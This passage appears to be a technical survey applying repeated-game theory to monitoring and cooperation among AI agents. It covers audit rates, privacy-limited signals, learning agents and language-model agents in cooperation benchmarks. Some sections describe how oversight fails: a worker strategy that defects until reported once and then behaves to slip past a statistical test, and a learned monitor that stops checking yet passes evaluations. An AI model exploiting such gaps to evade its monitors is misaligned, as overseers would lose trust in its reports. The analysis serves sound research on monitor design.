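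An equilibrium may not last either. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explain that a population can drift away from every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if any strategy can arise. When monitoring is free, for example, agents that always cooperate do exactly as well as the tit-for-tat players around them. These unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, and defectors can then spread. García and van Veelen conclude that the level of cooperation depends more on which new strategies agents try than on how sophisticated the agents are.

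*Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as reduced monitoring and applies this idea to people who use AI systems and developers who decide whether to make those systems safe. It finds that trusting strategies do not change which long-run outcomes are possible, but strongly affect which one the population reaches and how quickly. This is a reason to study how agents reach an outcome as well as which outcomes are stable. Developers tend to provide safe systems when users can check them easily and unsafe behaviour carries a real penalty.

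## How much information a large group needs

An agent can track one partner's actions, but not those of every member of a group of a thousand. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, work out how much such a group must learn about its members each period to keep them cooperating. Most folk theorems, including those for costly observation, fix the number of players and let the players grow more patient, so they can't show whether doubling a group's size doubles the information it needs.

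### One signal for the whole group

Suppose the members learn after each period only whether everyone cooperated or somebody defected. If nobody makes mistakes, this is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because a single defection changes the signal and the group can respond by ending cooperation.

Now suppose each member accidentally defects 1% of the time, independently of the others. In a group of a thousand, everyone cooperates in only about one period in 23,000. The signal nearly always shows a defection, so a member that defects on purpose almost never changes it. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when mistakes are independent and patience is held fixed, the information a group needs grows in proportion to its size.

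### Information per agent

Channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory, measures how much information a group can get about its members' actions. If a member is equally likely to have cooperated or defected, finding out which removes one bit of uncertainty, and a less reliable signal removes less. The channel capacity C is the most uncertainty about all the members' actions that the group's signals can remove per period, on average. Dividing C by the number of members, N, gives the information per agent. A group of 1,000 that learns what ten of its members did each period has a capacity of 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per agent.

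The results compare C/N with the discount rate, 1 − δ, which measures impatience.

- If C/N is far below the discount rate, cooperation is impossible. In every equilibrium, the average member does nearly what would pay it best if there were no future.
- If C/N is far above the discount rate, by a margin that also outweighs the logarithm of N, a folk theorem holds for suitable signals. The group can sustain almost any outcome that is clearly better for every member than an equilibrium of the one-period game.

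The signals must give separate evidence about each member, and a defection must noticeably change that evidence, not just the chance of very rare signals. The temptation to defect also must not grow with the size of the group, as it would for a seller that could undercut every rival and take a market that grows with the group.

The proof of the impossibility result starts from an inequality in Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*:

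gain from defecting ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Detectability is how much a defection changes the odds of the signals, and payoff variance is how much the agent's payoff varies in equilibrium. Suppose two partners have the payoffs from Ben-Porath and Kahneman's example, and signals about each partner's action are right only 55% of the time. The inequality implies that both can cooperate at most 91% of the time at δ = 0.99 and 48% at δ = 0.9.

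In a large group, a member's defection is detectable only if the signals carry information about that member. When members' mistakes are independent, information about one member reveals nothing about another, so the amounts for all N members add up to at most C, an average of at most C/N each. Adding members without adding information therefore makes each defection harder to detect, and a punishment that doesn't depend on a member's own action gives that member no reason to cooperate.

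### A thousand agents

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in a draft also called *Repeated Games with Many Players*, state the result for a group that receives K units of information per period. The outcome depends on the ratio

(1−δ)N / K.

Cooperation becomes impossible as this ratio grows without limit. If the ratio times log N shrinks to zero, a folk theorem holds under random auditing, in which the group picks a few members at random each period and everyone learns what those members did.

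With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.99, the ratio is 10/K. If each audit reveals one yes-or-no action, K, measured in bits, equals the number of audits.

| Audits per period | Ratio | Ratio × log N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The theorem doesn't establish where in this table cooperation begins, because it only describes what happens as the ratio tends to zero or infinity. The figures also depend on the choice of units. With the natural logarithms that Sugaya and Wolitzky use, every ratio would be 44% higher. The 2026 version gives an explicit bound, but it is very loose. If members slip 1% of the time, δ is 0.99 and the group sees one yes-or-no signal per period, the bound doesn't rule anything out until the group has about 1.3 million members.

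A direct calculation gives a better idea of the numbers. Suppose, as in the group with a director, that membership is worth 1 per period and defecting brings an extra 1. Each member now does the opposite of what it intends 10% of the time. The group excludes any member that an audit catches defecting, and a newcomer takes its place. If the group audits each member with probability p, defecting on purpose raises the chance of exclusion from 0.1p to 0.9p. Allowing for the risk that honest members run, cooperation pays when

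0.7 × p ≥ (1−δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.99, p must be at least 0.0144, so a group of 1,000 needs about 15 audits per period. The ratio is then about 0.7, so in this example cooperation becomes possible when the ratio is close to 1.

The factor of log N arises because the general proof divides time into long blocks and uses the audits in one block to set members' payoffs in the next. Each member faces an audit with probability of about K/N, so each audit must change that member's payoff by an amount proportional to N/K. If one member happens to be audited unusually often, the next block can't deliver the payoff that member is due, and everyone's behaviour has to change. The blocks must be long enough to make this unlikely for all N members at once. With ten audits per period, a given member waits 100 periods on average for its next audit, but the group takes roughly 700 periods to audit everybody. The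 factor doesn't appear in the example with exclusion, because excluding one member doesn't affect the others.

### Auditing individuals or watching the total

A single figure, such as a market price or the group's total output measured with a fixed amount of noise, covers every member. But the information in it doesn't grow with the group, so the information per agent shrinks as members join. Separate ratings for each member avoid this problem, as do encounters in which each agent sees what its partner did.

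A poor total also doesn't reveal who defected, so the group can only punish everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if all members' future payoffs rise and fall together, the patience needed for cooperation, measured by 1/(1−δ), grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group. The best scheme of this kind punishes everyone when the number of defections reaches some threshold. If the threshold is low, accidents trigger the punishment so often that the gains from cooperation are lost, and if it is high, one more defection rarely changes whether the group is punished.

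In this example, the payoffs and the 10% rate of mistakes are the same, but the group counts the defections in each period exactly and stops cooperating for ever when they reach a threshold. The table shows the threshold that works best and how long members must expect the relationship to last.

| Members | Defections that end cooperation | Expected periods needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 16 |
| 100 | 22 | 28,000 |
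| 1,000 | 213 | More than 10²⁷ |

With individual audits, a group of 1,000 members needed an expected 100 periods and 15 audits per period. More accurate counting can't close this gap, because the count is already exact.

The philosopher David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each knows the project will fail without him, but a thousand people cannot. The result on collective punishment supports Hume's reasoning, but large groups do cooperate when they can punish individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members that accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. The federation monitors each member's sales and can impound a violator's syrup, impose fines and eventually seize the farm. Its members seem to fear these penalties rather than a general price war.

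Random auditing also works well because it changes only a few members' payoffs at a time, so the group can change each of them by much more than under joint monitoring. Joint monitoring, which combines many members' actions into one signal, changes many payoffs at once, and the group can change them only slightly before it gives up much of the benefit of cooperating. The larger changes under auditing make up for each member's lower influence on the signal. By the formulas in Sugaya and Wolitzky's draft, with N = 1,000 and K = 10, the average member's influence is of the order of √(K/N), or 10%, under the best joint monitoring, but only K/N, or 1%, under random auditing. The draft leaves open whether joint monitoring might still do slightly better.

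### What a director can cover

If a director can make only a fixed number of checks per period, it can keep only a group of limited size cooperative. In the example with exclusion, a group of 2,000 needs either 29 checks instead of 15 or agents about twice as patient. The director should check individual agents at random instead of reading a summary of what the whole group produced. This assumes that the director actually checks and reports honestly, which requires the fee and secret tests described earlier.

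Changing who sees the director's findings can't make up for too few checks. The inequality in Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 paper holds even if a neutral mediator receives all the signals and privately tells each agent what to do. No other way of sharing the same information supports more outcomes.

The number of responses available to a director also matters. *When are nonanonymous players negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies a large player that observes many small players with noise. If the number of actions available to the large player stays bounded as the group grows, the small players become negligible, and the equilibria approach those of a game with infinitely many small players. A director that could only choose between "carry on" and "stop everything" would meet this condition.

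Random auditing of everybody is wasteful if only a few agents are tempted to defect. In an example from Sugaya and Wolitzky, one seller deals with many buyers. The seller gains by cutting quality, but each buyer already does what is best for itself. Watching the seller takes at most one bit per period. If players make mistakes 10% of the time, good quality is sustainable once δ reaches about 0.59, however many buyers there are. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which limits the average temptation that members resist and so allows a few of them to resist a large one. If only five of a director's thousand agents can spend money, the director might do best to watch those five.

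The impossibility result also requires agents to make mistakes independently, and copies of one language model may not. If mistakes are independent between teams of ten but not within them, the theorem still holds, but with ten times the capacity in the formula. If all members' mistakes are connected, group size no longer appears in the bound. Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether a version of their result holds under weaker forms of independence.

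### Signals that protect privacy

Agents' logs may contain their clients' data, so an operator might publish only totals with noise added. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) show in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* how this can undermine cooperation. They use differential privacy, a computer science standard that limits how much one person's data can affect what is published. In monitoring, this means that a change in one agent's action can change the probability of any set of signals by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus γ.

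If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε is small, then in equilibrium no agent ever passes up an immediate gain larger than

δ/(1−δ) × (ε + γ).

The limit exists because the privacy guarantee restricts how much an agent's later payoffs can depend on what it did. With strong enough privacy, agents do almost exactly what maximizes their payoff in the current period. This result is called an anti-folk theorem because it shows that repeating the game barely changes how agents behave.

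Random auditing of k agents out of N satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and γ = k/N. For 1,000 agents at δ = 0.99, with one audit per period, no agent will give up more than 9.9% of the range of payoffs. With ten audits the limit is 99%, which rules out almost nothing. If the group instead publishes the share of agents that took each action, with a fixed amount of random noise added, the limit falls almost in proportion to 1/N.

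Pai and colleagues bound what agents give up in each period separately, whereas Sugaya and Wolitzky bound the average over the whole game. A scheme can create strong incentives in one period by making later payoffs depend heavily on what happens then, but it can't do this in every period. Bounding the average therefore rules out cooperation in more cases. Sugaya and Wolitzky say the older arguments would replace 1−δ with its square, so the ratio for 1,000 agents at δ = 0.99 would be only 0.1/K.

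Weak signals also prevent harmful cooperation. In one of Pai and colleagues' examples, firms choose how much to produce and see only a noisy market price. As the number of firms grows, they can no longer sustain a cartel. The same should apply to sellers' pricing agents if they can't see each other's output or prices.

### Members that always defect

A large group of agents will probably include a few faulty ones that always defect. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that such members can prevent cooperation even if everyone sees every action. The paper considers groups in which all members have the same role and each has a small, independent chance of always defecting.

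Cooperation fails if an agent that always defects is certain to earn more than the group's average. A rational agent could imitate these defectors, and since nobody knows in advance how many there are, one more would barely change how the group behaves. Imitation is unprofitable only if rational agents already earn almost as much as the defectors, which requires that they nearly always defect too.

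The group therefore needs punishments that hurt defectors more than everyone else. Suppose members can contribute to a shared project and send each other money, with a small loss on each transfer. Rewarding contributors doesn't help, because a member that contributes nothing and sends nothing still ends up better off than average. The group can sustain contributions if it can fine members that don't contribute.

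## Learning algorithms as players and as monitors

The players in these models know one another's strategies from the start. A learning agent has to find out by trial and error what the others do and which actions bring the most reward, often while the others are learning too. While learning, it changes its behaviour and defects by accident. It almost never finds two options exactly equal in value, and it has no reason to avoid a punishment it has never experienced.

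### Partners that keep changing

The standard learning agent is the Q-learner. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q, for each action in each situation it can recognise. Q is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each period the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

new Q = old Q + step × (reward + δ × best Q in the next situation − old Q).

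The step, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one experience counts.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the situation is usually what both players did in the last few periods. An agent that remembers one period faces four situations and can learn a form of grim trigger, in which it cooperates if both players cooperated last time and otherwise defects. Remembering ten periods gives about a million situations. Remembering the 150-period segments in Ben-Porath and Kahneman's scheme would give about 10⁹⁰, so somebody would have to design a compact summary of the past before a Q-learner could use the scheme.

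A Q-learner reliably finds the best policy if its environment follows fixed rules. A partner that is also learning breaks this condition, because the rewards an agent recorded earlier depended on how its partner behaved at the time. Two learners may settle on stable policies, or they may keep cycling through different ones.

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that learners can nevertheless sustain nearly everything the folk theorem allows. Take any outcome that gives each agent more than the others could hold it to with unrandomised actions. If the agents are patient enough, some equilibrium with a limited memory comes close to that outcome. Q-learners that start near this equilibrium will probably go on preferring its actions for ever, and the probability can be as close to 1 as one likes. The result requires that

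- the agents' initial estimates are already close to those of the equilibrium
- the steps are small and shrink over time
- the agents remember enough periods
- every deviation from the equilibrium makes the deviator strictly worse off
- the agents see each other's actions, or at least the same public signal.

The first requirement is the harder one to meet. Permanent defection is also a strict equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem applies equally to learners that start near defection. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that standard algorithms tend to discover cooperative equilibria, but a proof that agents stay near an equilibrium doesn't show that they will find it. They leave open how close to each equilibrium learners must start in order to reach it.

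Agents that reason about their partners may depend less on where they start. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, models an agent that assigns a probability to each strategy its partner might be following. After every period, the agent updates these probabilities, draws one strategy at random according to them, and plays the best response to it.

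Acting on a single draw lowers an agent's payoff at first. Kang shows that the loss, as a share of the range of payoffs, is at most the chance that two independent draws differ. An agent that is 90% sure of one strategy and gives 10% to another can lose up to 18% of that range, while one that is 99% sure can lose up to 2%. The loss shrinks as evidence accumulates, and play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

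However, the true strategy has to be on the agent's list, and experience has to distinguish it from any other strategy that would call for a different response. The agents also see every action without paying to monitor. An agent that observed its partner in only one period out of 19 would collect evidence 19 times more slowly. Permanent defection is again one of the equilibria the agents may reach. Kang proves that if agents predict only their partner's next action and respond to that alone, they end up near an equilibrium of the one-period game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

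### Punishments an agent has never met

If the threat of punishment deters every defection, the punishment is never carried out. This limits what Askenazi-Golan and colleagues can prove about agents that adjust their strategies directly in whatever direction raises their payoff. An agent's plan for a situation that never arises doesn't affect its reward, so the reward can't correct the plan. The theorem for these agents therefore guarantees only that they behave as the equilibrium requires in situations that do arise, and their plans for punishing a defection may have changed without anybody noticing.

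Agents that occasionally defect will be punished, but only rarely if monitoring is sparse. In the group of ten workers with a director, a worker gains 1 by defecting and loses 19 if excluded, so checking each worker with probability 0.053 is just enough to deter an agent that knows these figures. If the director checks almost twice as often, with probability 0.1, a worker that defects loses 0.9 on average.

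A learner that has defected six times has a 53% chance of never having been caught, in which case defection looks profitable from its own records. Outcomes vary so much that it would need about 160 defections before its average result was likely to be at least two standard errors below zero. If it defects in 2% of periods, that takes about 8,000 periods. Large, rare penalties are therefore a poor way to teach agents that can only learn from their own results, although they do deter agents that can calculate the expected loss.

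Permanent exclusion also removes an agent from the group just when it has learned its lesson. Developers could avoid this by first training agents in many simulated groups. Short suspensions would also let an agent apply what it learned, but a milder punishment requires more checks.

### Exploration that looks like defection

Learners defect by accident because they have to explore, trying actions that currently look worse in case they turn out better. Under the usual rule, a learner takes the action with the highest estimated payoff most of the time and a random one otherwise.

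Suppose each of the ten workers explores by defecting in 2% of periods. If everyone sees every action and a single defection ends cooperation for good, the probability that a period passes without a defection is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and cooperation lasts about 5.5 periods on average. If the group instead sees each worker's action with probability 0.053, the first detected defection comes after about 95 periods on average.

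Watching less therefore helps a group that punishes everybody for one member's defection. The group can't watch too little, though, because members that expect cooperation to collapse anyway have less to lose by defecting. So at δ = 0.95, the group now has to check each worker with probability 0.067 instead of 0.053. The first detected accident then comes after about 75 periods, and the workers get about 80% of what lasting cooperation would be worth to them, compared with 22% under full observation.

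Punishing only the culprit helps much more. At the original rate of checking, a worker would go about 940 periods on average before the director saw one of its accidents. But the group would still eventually lose every honest worker because of accidents that come from learning.

The agents could also stop exploring once they have settled on a policy. They would then miss changes, such as a partner that had begun to defect or a director that had stopped checking.

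### Waiting for evidence before punishing

A group can instead tolerate accidents at the expected rate and punish only when an agent defects more often than that. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this with a running statistical test. The paper compares the test to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's blood values over years and impose sanctions only when natural variation has become an unlikely explanation.

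The agents first agree how often each of them may take each action, for instance defecting in 2% of periods. Each agent then has a score, which starts at 1. Whenever the group observes the agent's action, it multiplies the score by

(probability of that action, estimated from the agent's record so far) / (agreed probability of that action).

The score tends not to grow while the agent keeps to the agreement. If the group of N agents punishes when any agent's score reaches N/γ, the chance that it ever punishes without cause is at most γ, however long the game lasts. For ten agents and γ = 5%, the threshold is 200.

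An agent that always defects gets caught almost immediately. The group has no record at first, so it gives each action a probability of one half, and the first defection multiplies the score by 0.5/0.02 = 25. The second multiplies it by about 33, to 833. An agent that defects in 12% of periods instead of 2% is much harder to distinguish from an honest one. By the same formula, its score typically takes about 65 observations to reach the threshold.

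Capitaine and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average delay, but it is very loose. If d is the difference between the actual and the agreed frequencies, the limit is the sum of

10 × ln(1/γ)/d²

and a second term that grows with 1/d⁵. For d = 0.1 and γ = 5%, the first term alone is about 3,000 rounds.

The longer detection takes, the more patient the players must be to sustain cooperation. In the condition for cooperation, δ raised to the power of the expected delay replaces the discount factor δ. If δ = 1/2 would be enough with immediate detection, a delay of 65 rounds requires a δ of about 0.99.

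This assumes that the group sees every action at no cost. A director that sees 5.3% of actions needs about 38 periods to observe two of them and about 1,200 to observe 65. The director could observe more often, but that uses up the saving that made a director attractive. To deter a worker that always defects, it now has to observe with probability 0.127, which is 2.4 times the probability needed when one observed defection was enough for exclusion.

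Even that fails against a worker that defects until the director has reported it once and then behaves. Such a worker gains whatever the rate of checking, because the first report has no consequences. Its score then falls as the director sees it cooperate, and after a while it can defect again. Capitaine and colleagues exclude this strategy by assuming that a deviating agent does so at a fixed frequency.

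Their second test covers agents that change their behaviour. The group divides time into blocks, compares each agent's action frequencies in a block with the agreed ones, and then starts over, so an agent can't use past good behaviour to offset later deviations. But every test has some chance of error, so the group is certain to punish an innocent agent eventually. The proof also uses very long blocks, about 1.3 million rounds for ten agents with two actions each and a tolerance of 0.1. A practical version would presumably use shorter blocks and accept weaker guarantees.

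Neither test accounts for how much an agent gains from a defection. An agent allowed to defect in 2% of periods can save its defections for the jobs where it gains most. Honest learners may also register as violators because their behaviour drifts during training.

### Arrangements that need exact patience

Several schemes for costly monitoring rely on players that randomise because they are exactly indifferent between their options. A Q-learner estimates each action's value from a limited number of experiences, so two estimates hardly ever tie, and the agent takes the action with the higher estimate. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues restrict their theorem to punishments that don't involve randomising, because Q-learners generally can't learn those that do.

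Better estimates would not solve the problem if agents don't know how patient their partners are. Suppose looking lowers a partner's payoff by 3, and the scheme compensates the partner in the next period. A designer who believes the partner's discount factor δ is 0.99 would set the compensation at 3/0.99 ≈ 3.03. A partner whose δ is 0.98 values that compensation at 2.97 and never looks, while one whose δ is 0.995 values it at 3.015 and looks every time. A learning agent's developers choose its discount factor and may not disclose it to the developers of other agents.

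*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal test. A Blackwell equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium for every discount factor above some threshold. Players need to know only that everyone is patient enough, not exactly how patient. Grim trigger passes this test in the prisoner's dilemma because a threat that deters a player with discount factor δ = 1/2 also deters a more patient one.

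The test becomes harder to pass as information gets worse:

| What players see | What can survive as a Blackwell equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Every action | Nearly everything the folk theorem allows, apart from some punishments that need randomising |
| The same noisy signal, without a public lottery | In almost all games, only unrandomised actions and equilibria of the one-period game |
| Separate private signals with independent errors | In the prisoner's dilemma, only permanent defection |

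In one of their examples, two players see a public signal that is good with probability 90% if both cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both defect. If the players don't randomise their actions, the best payoff they can both get is 1. They can raise it to about 1.04 if each sometimes defects at random, because a defection is far easier to detect when the partner is defecting too. But this requires later payoffs that exactly match the players' discount factor, so it fails the test.

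Cavounidis and colleagues don't consider the cost of observation, but their reasoning applies to it. The mutual checks of Ben-Porath and Kahneman and those of Hino should fail, because both depend on players being exactly indifferent between looking and not looking. A director does better because a source outside the group decides whom the director checks and which checks are tests, so nobody has to be indifferent. The conditions for working and for looking are inequalities that become easier to satisfy as δ rises. A group that sets its rates of checking and testing somewhat above the minimum can misjudge its members' patience and still cooperate.

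### Monitors that learn not to look

Learning creates a different problem for the director. Exploration makes workers defect too often, but a director that finds too few defections learns that monitoring is a waste of effort. This is the inspection game again, except that the director learns its strategy from experience.

Suppose a check costs the monitor 1 and finding a violation earns it 5. The monitor initially estimates the net value of a check at 1 and learns with a step size of 0.1. Each check that finds nothing moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards −1. After seven such checks in a row, the estimate is below zero, which is the value of not checking, and from then on the monitor checks only when it explores. This happens sooner when workers violate less often.

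Workers' accidental defections give the monitor little reason to check. If they occur in 2% of jobs and the reward for finding a violation is 5, the expected net payoff of a check is 5 × 0.02 − 1 = −0.9. The reward would have to be 50 before accidents alone kept the monitor checking. With a reward of 5, a check breaks even if it finds a violation one time in five. Planted deviations could raise the rate to that level, and here they would serve as training data as well as a test.

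What happens next depends on whether the agents keep learning. If they do, the workers learn that they can defect safely, the monitor's occasional checks start to find violations, and it begins to check more often again. If the developers freeze the monitor after training it in a well-behaved group, it will not make this correction. It may also have passed every evaluation, since "all well" was the correct report throughout.

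This conclusion follows from the update rule, not from an experiment. The experiments on learned reputation come closest to addressing the question, but their agents lose no payoff by observing others.

### Learning what a reputation means

A reputation equilibrium requires learners to agree on which label means "good" and which behaviour earns it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) studied these two coordination problems separately, using simple Q-learners, in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*.

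Ten agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes. In each meeting, each agent could give up 1 to give the other a larger benefit. Each agent had a public label, 0 or 1, with no preset meaning. In the first experiments, a central authority assigned the labels by the STERN rule, which gives agents a good label for helping good partners and for refusing to help bad ones. The agents only had to learn how to respond to the labels, and they explored in 10% of their decisions throughout.

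The learning agents mostly learned to ignore the reputation labels. When the benefit of cooperation was 5, they cooperated hardly more than under a rule that gave everyone a bad label whatever they did. At a benefit of 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Evolutionary models in which agents copy successful peers had predicted 70% or more at a benefit of 5. Defecting against everyone is still an equilibrium when labels are available, and it is the safer choice early in training, when the other agents behave erratically.

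Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. The first replaced some learners with fixed agents that always helped partners labelled 1 and refused to help the rest. Once these made up 20% of the group, the learners reliably adopted the same policy. The second added to each agent's reward the payoff it would get from meeting a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because some agents learned to help partners labelled 1 and others those labelled 0. With both remedies together, a group with 5% fixed agents was enough for 90% cooperation.

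The agents then also had to assign the labels. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged the two participants and got no reward for judging well. Cooperation did not develop without help. When half the group were fixed agents, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%, and adding the self-encounter reward raised it to 80%.

In that last case the agents usually settled on a form of image scoring that counts only an agent's last action. Anastassacos and colleagues call the result a stable equilibrium. But Clark and colleagues' result rules out strict cooperative equilibria based on such records in two-way donation games like this one. The fixed agents and the altered reward probably kept the outcome stable.

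*Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removed both supports. Its agents, called COOPER, are neural networks that learn simultaneously how to rate others and how to act on the ratings, from the game's rewards alone. Ratings run from −1 to 1. One part of the network combines the ratings that neighbours pass on, and another revises them after direct encounters. An agent that helps another loses 0.3, and the recipient gains 0.5.

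The main test used ten agents on a network where a few agents have many neighbours. The table shows how often the agents cooperated after training, and what happened when one condition changed.

| Condition | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Ten agents, all ratings start at 0, honest gossip | 73% |
| 30 agents | 40% |
| 60 agents | 34% |
| All ratings start at 1 | 38% |
| All ratings start at −1 | 56% |
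| Ratings start at random | 48% |
| Agents may pass on false ratings | 47% |

Song and colleagues suspect that larger groups cooperate less because gossip takes longer to travel between two agents, about three steps in a group of 60 and fewer than two in a group of ten. The larger groups may also have needed more training, since all groups received the same amount. These explanations fit the effect of the starting ratings less well. That effect suggests that the agents' early history largely determines which convention they adopt, as expected from a theorem that holds only near an equilibrium.

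The conventions can be strange. When every agent was connected to every other, the agents learned to lower a partner's rating by about 1 after cooperating with it and raise it by about 1 after defecting. They cooperated with a partner rated 0 and defected against one rated −1, so each agent alternated between cooperating and defecting, whatever its partner did.

Two such agents each earn 0.2 in every second period. Song and colleagues call this a Nash equilibrium, and check it by having one agent defect once and then return to the rule, which leaves it no better off in total. But an agent that defected every time would earn 0.5 in every second period, because its partner would keep alternating. The agents had stopped exploring, so they kept following a rule that does not deter defection.

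COOPER did better when it joined a group that already had a convention. A single COOPER agent played with nine agents that had a fixed strategy of defecting against anyone without a high enough rating. It learned to cooperate until its own rating was high enough. Its good ratings of the others then spread through the network, and those nine agents began to cooperate with each other too.

### Tracing a reward back through gossip

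Learners struggle with reputation partly because the reward for helping arrives indirectly. When A helps B, B reports on A, the report changes how C treats A, and C's action changes what others think of C. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, call this the influence attribution problem. An ordinary learner sees only that its total reward rose or fell, and has to guess which of its many actions was responsible.

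Their agent works the connection out, in three steps:

1. It watches the others and fits a model of how each of them acts and reports.
2. It replays past sequences of meetings with these models in place of the real agents.
3. It calculates, with the chain rule of calculus, how a small change in each of its own actions and reports would have altered its later rewards, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

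In the main experiment, the agent played with two others. One always defected, and the other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were better. The agent had to learn both whom to help and what to report. It earned 99% of what full cooperation would have earned. Standard learning methods settled on giving almost nothing to anyone.

The figure fell to 79% when no pair could meet twice in an episode, which left reputation as the only link between encounters. The agent still chose well whom to help, but it sent the same report about everyone. A report about someone the agent will never meet again has very little effect on its reward, and the signal for learning to report well was five times weaker. Like an idle monitor, the agent sent reports that carried no information, although sending useful ones would not have reduced its reward.

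Lin and colleagues trained one learner at a time against partners with fixed rules. If all the agents learned in this way, their models of each other would keep going out of date. The method also does not favour honesty or cooperation as such. The agent needed to improve the generous partner's reputation because that partner then gave more, and it was truthful only where that raised its own payoff. In a version with the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned to defect against partners in good standing for the higher immediate payoff.

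## Language-model agents in test games and working teams

The learning agents of the last section began training without any notion of reputation or punishment. Language models were trained on a great deal of human writing about both, so they can act on a rule as soon as a prompt describes it. Researchers have tested whether this makes them cooperate in games and in working teams. In the games, agents earn their own points, so the results show how models respond to incentives. In most of the working teams, agents share a task and earn nothing individually, so the results mainly show the effect of who has which job.

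### Four dilemmas and several remedies

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, matched six players against each other: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and the others from 2025. The prompts told every player to maximise its own points in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors 1 each. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0.
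- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the cheaper seller and minus $2 for the dearer one. Undercutting by a dollar pays until both are at $2.
- **Trust game.** One agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect.
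- **Public goods game.** Three agents each keep one unit or put it in a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.

The agents played each game on its own and then with one of these remedies:

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again and see their last three rounds. The discount factor is 0.8.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, and agents see what happened in a new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version adds the histories of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
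- **Mediation.** An agent can hand its move to a mediator whose plan is public, for instance to cooperate if everybody delegates and otherwise defect.
- **Contracts.** The agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

For mediation and contracts, every agent drafted a proposal, the group voted, and everyone played under the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each remedy, although permanent defection also remains an equilibrium.

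The table gives average earnings on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
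| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

Without a remedy, the newer models nearly always defected. Only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it mostly kept its money in the public goods game. Each match-up ran only three times, so small differences between cells mean little.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who gradually switch to whichever model earns more. Without a remedy, average earnings fell to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, they rose to at least 99%, partly because users abandoned models that handled the remedies badly, such as GPT-4o. Repetition's modest score in the table is therefore due in large part to the mix of players. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

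### Why reputation lagged behind

The incentives were strong enough for reputation to work. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting. If later partners defect in response for as long as they can see that defection, the player loses 1 in each of at least three later rounds, a total of at least 1.95 after discounting. The simpler record also showed both sides' actions, which Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky had found sufficient for cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, though the records they studied went back further.

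The models used this information poorly. Most of them defected at least half the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when nobody had a record. They then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Punishing defectors would have been sensible if the models had also rewarded good records. Their written reasoning about reputation mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of cases and hardly ever mentioned returning good behaviour.

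Cooperation fell slightly when agents had fuller histories. Reputation worked better when the discount factor was lower, even though future partners then matter less. The models evidently did not weigh immediate gains against future treatment in the way the theory assumes. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, some models reached almost full cooperation through gossip, but each group consisted of copies of one model, and agents stated outright in their messages whether they approved.

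Once the group had adopted a good contract, cooperating was already an agent's best move in the current round, so the agent didn't have to predict how strangers would read its record. Cooperation was at least as good as defection, whatever the others did, under 94% of the contracts proposed in the public goods game and 81% of those proposed in the prisoner's dilemma.

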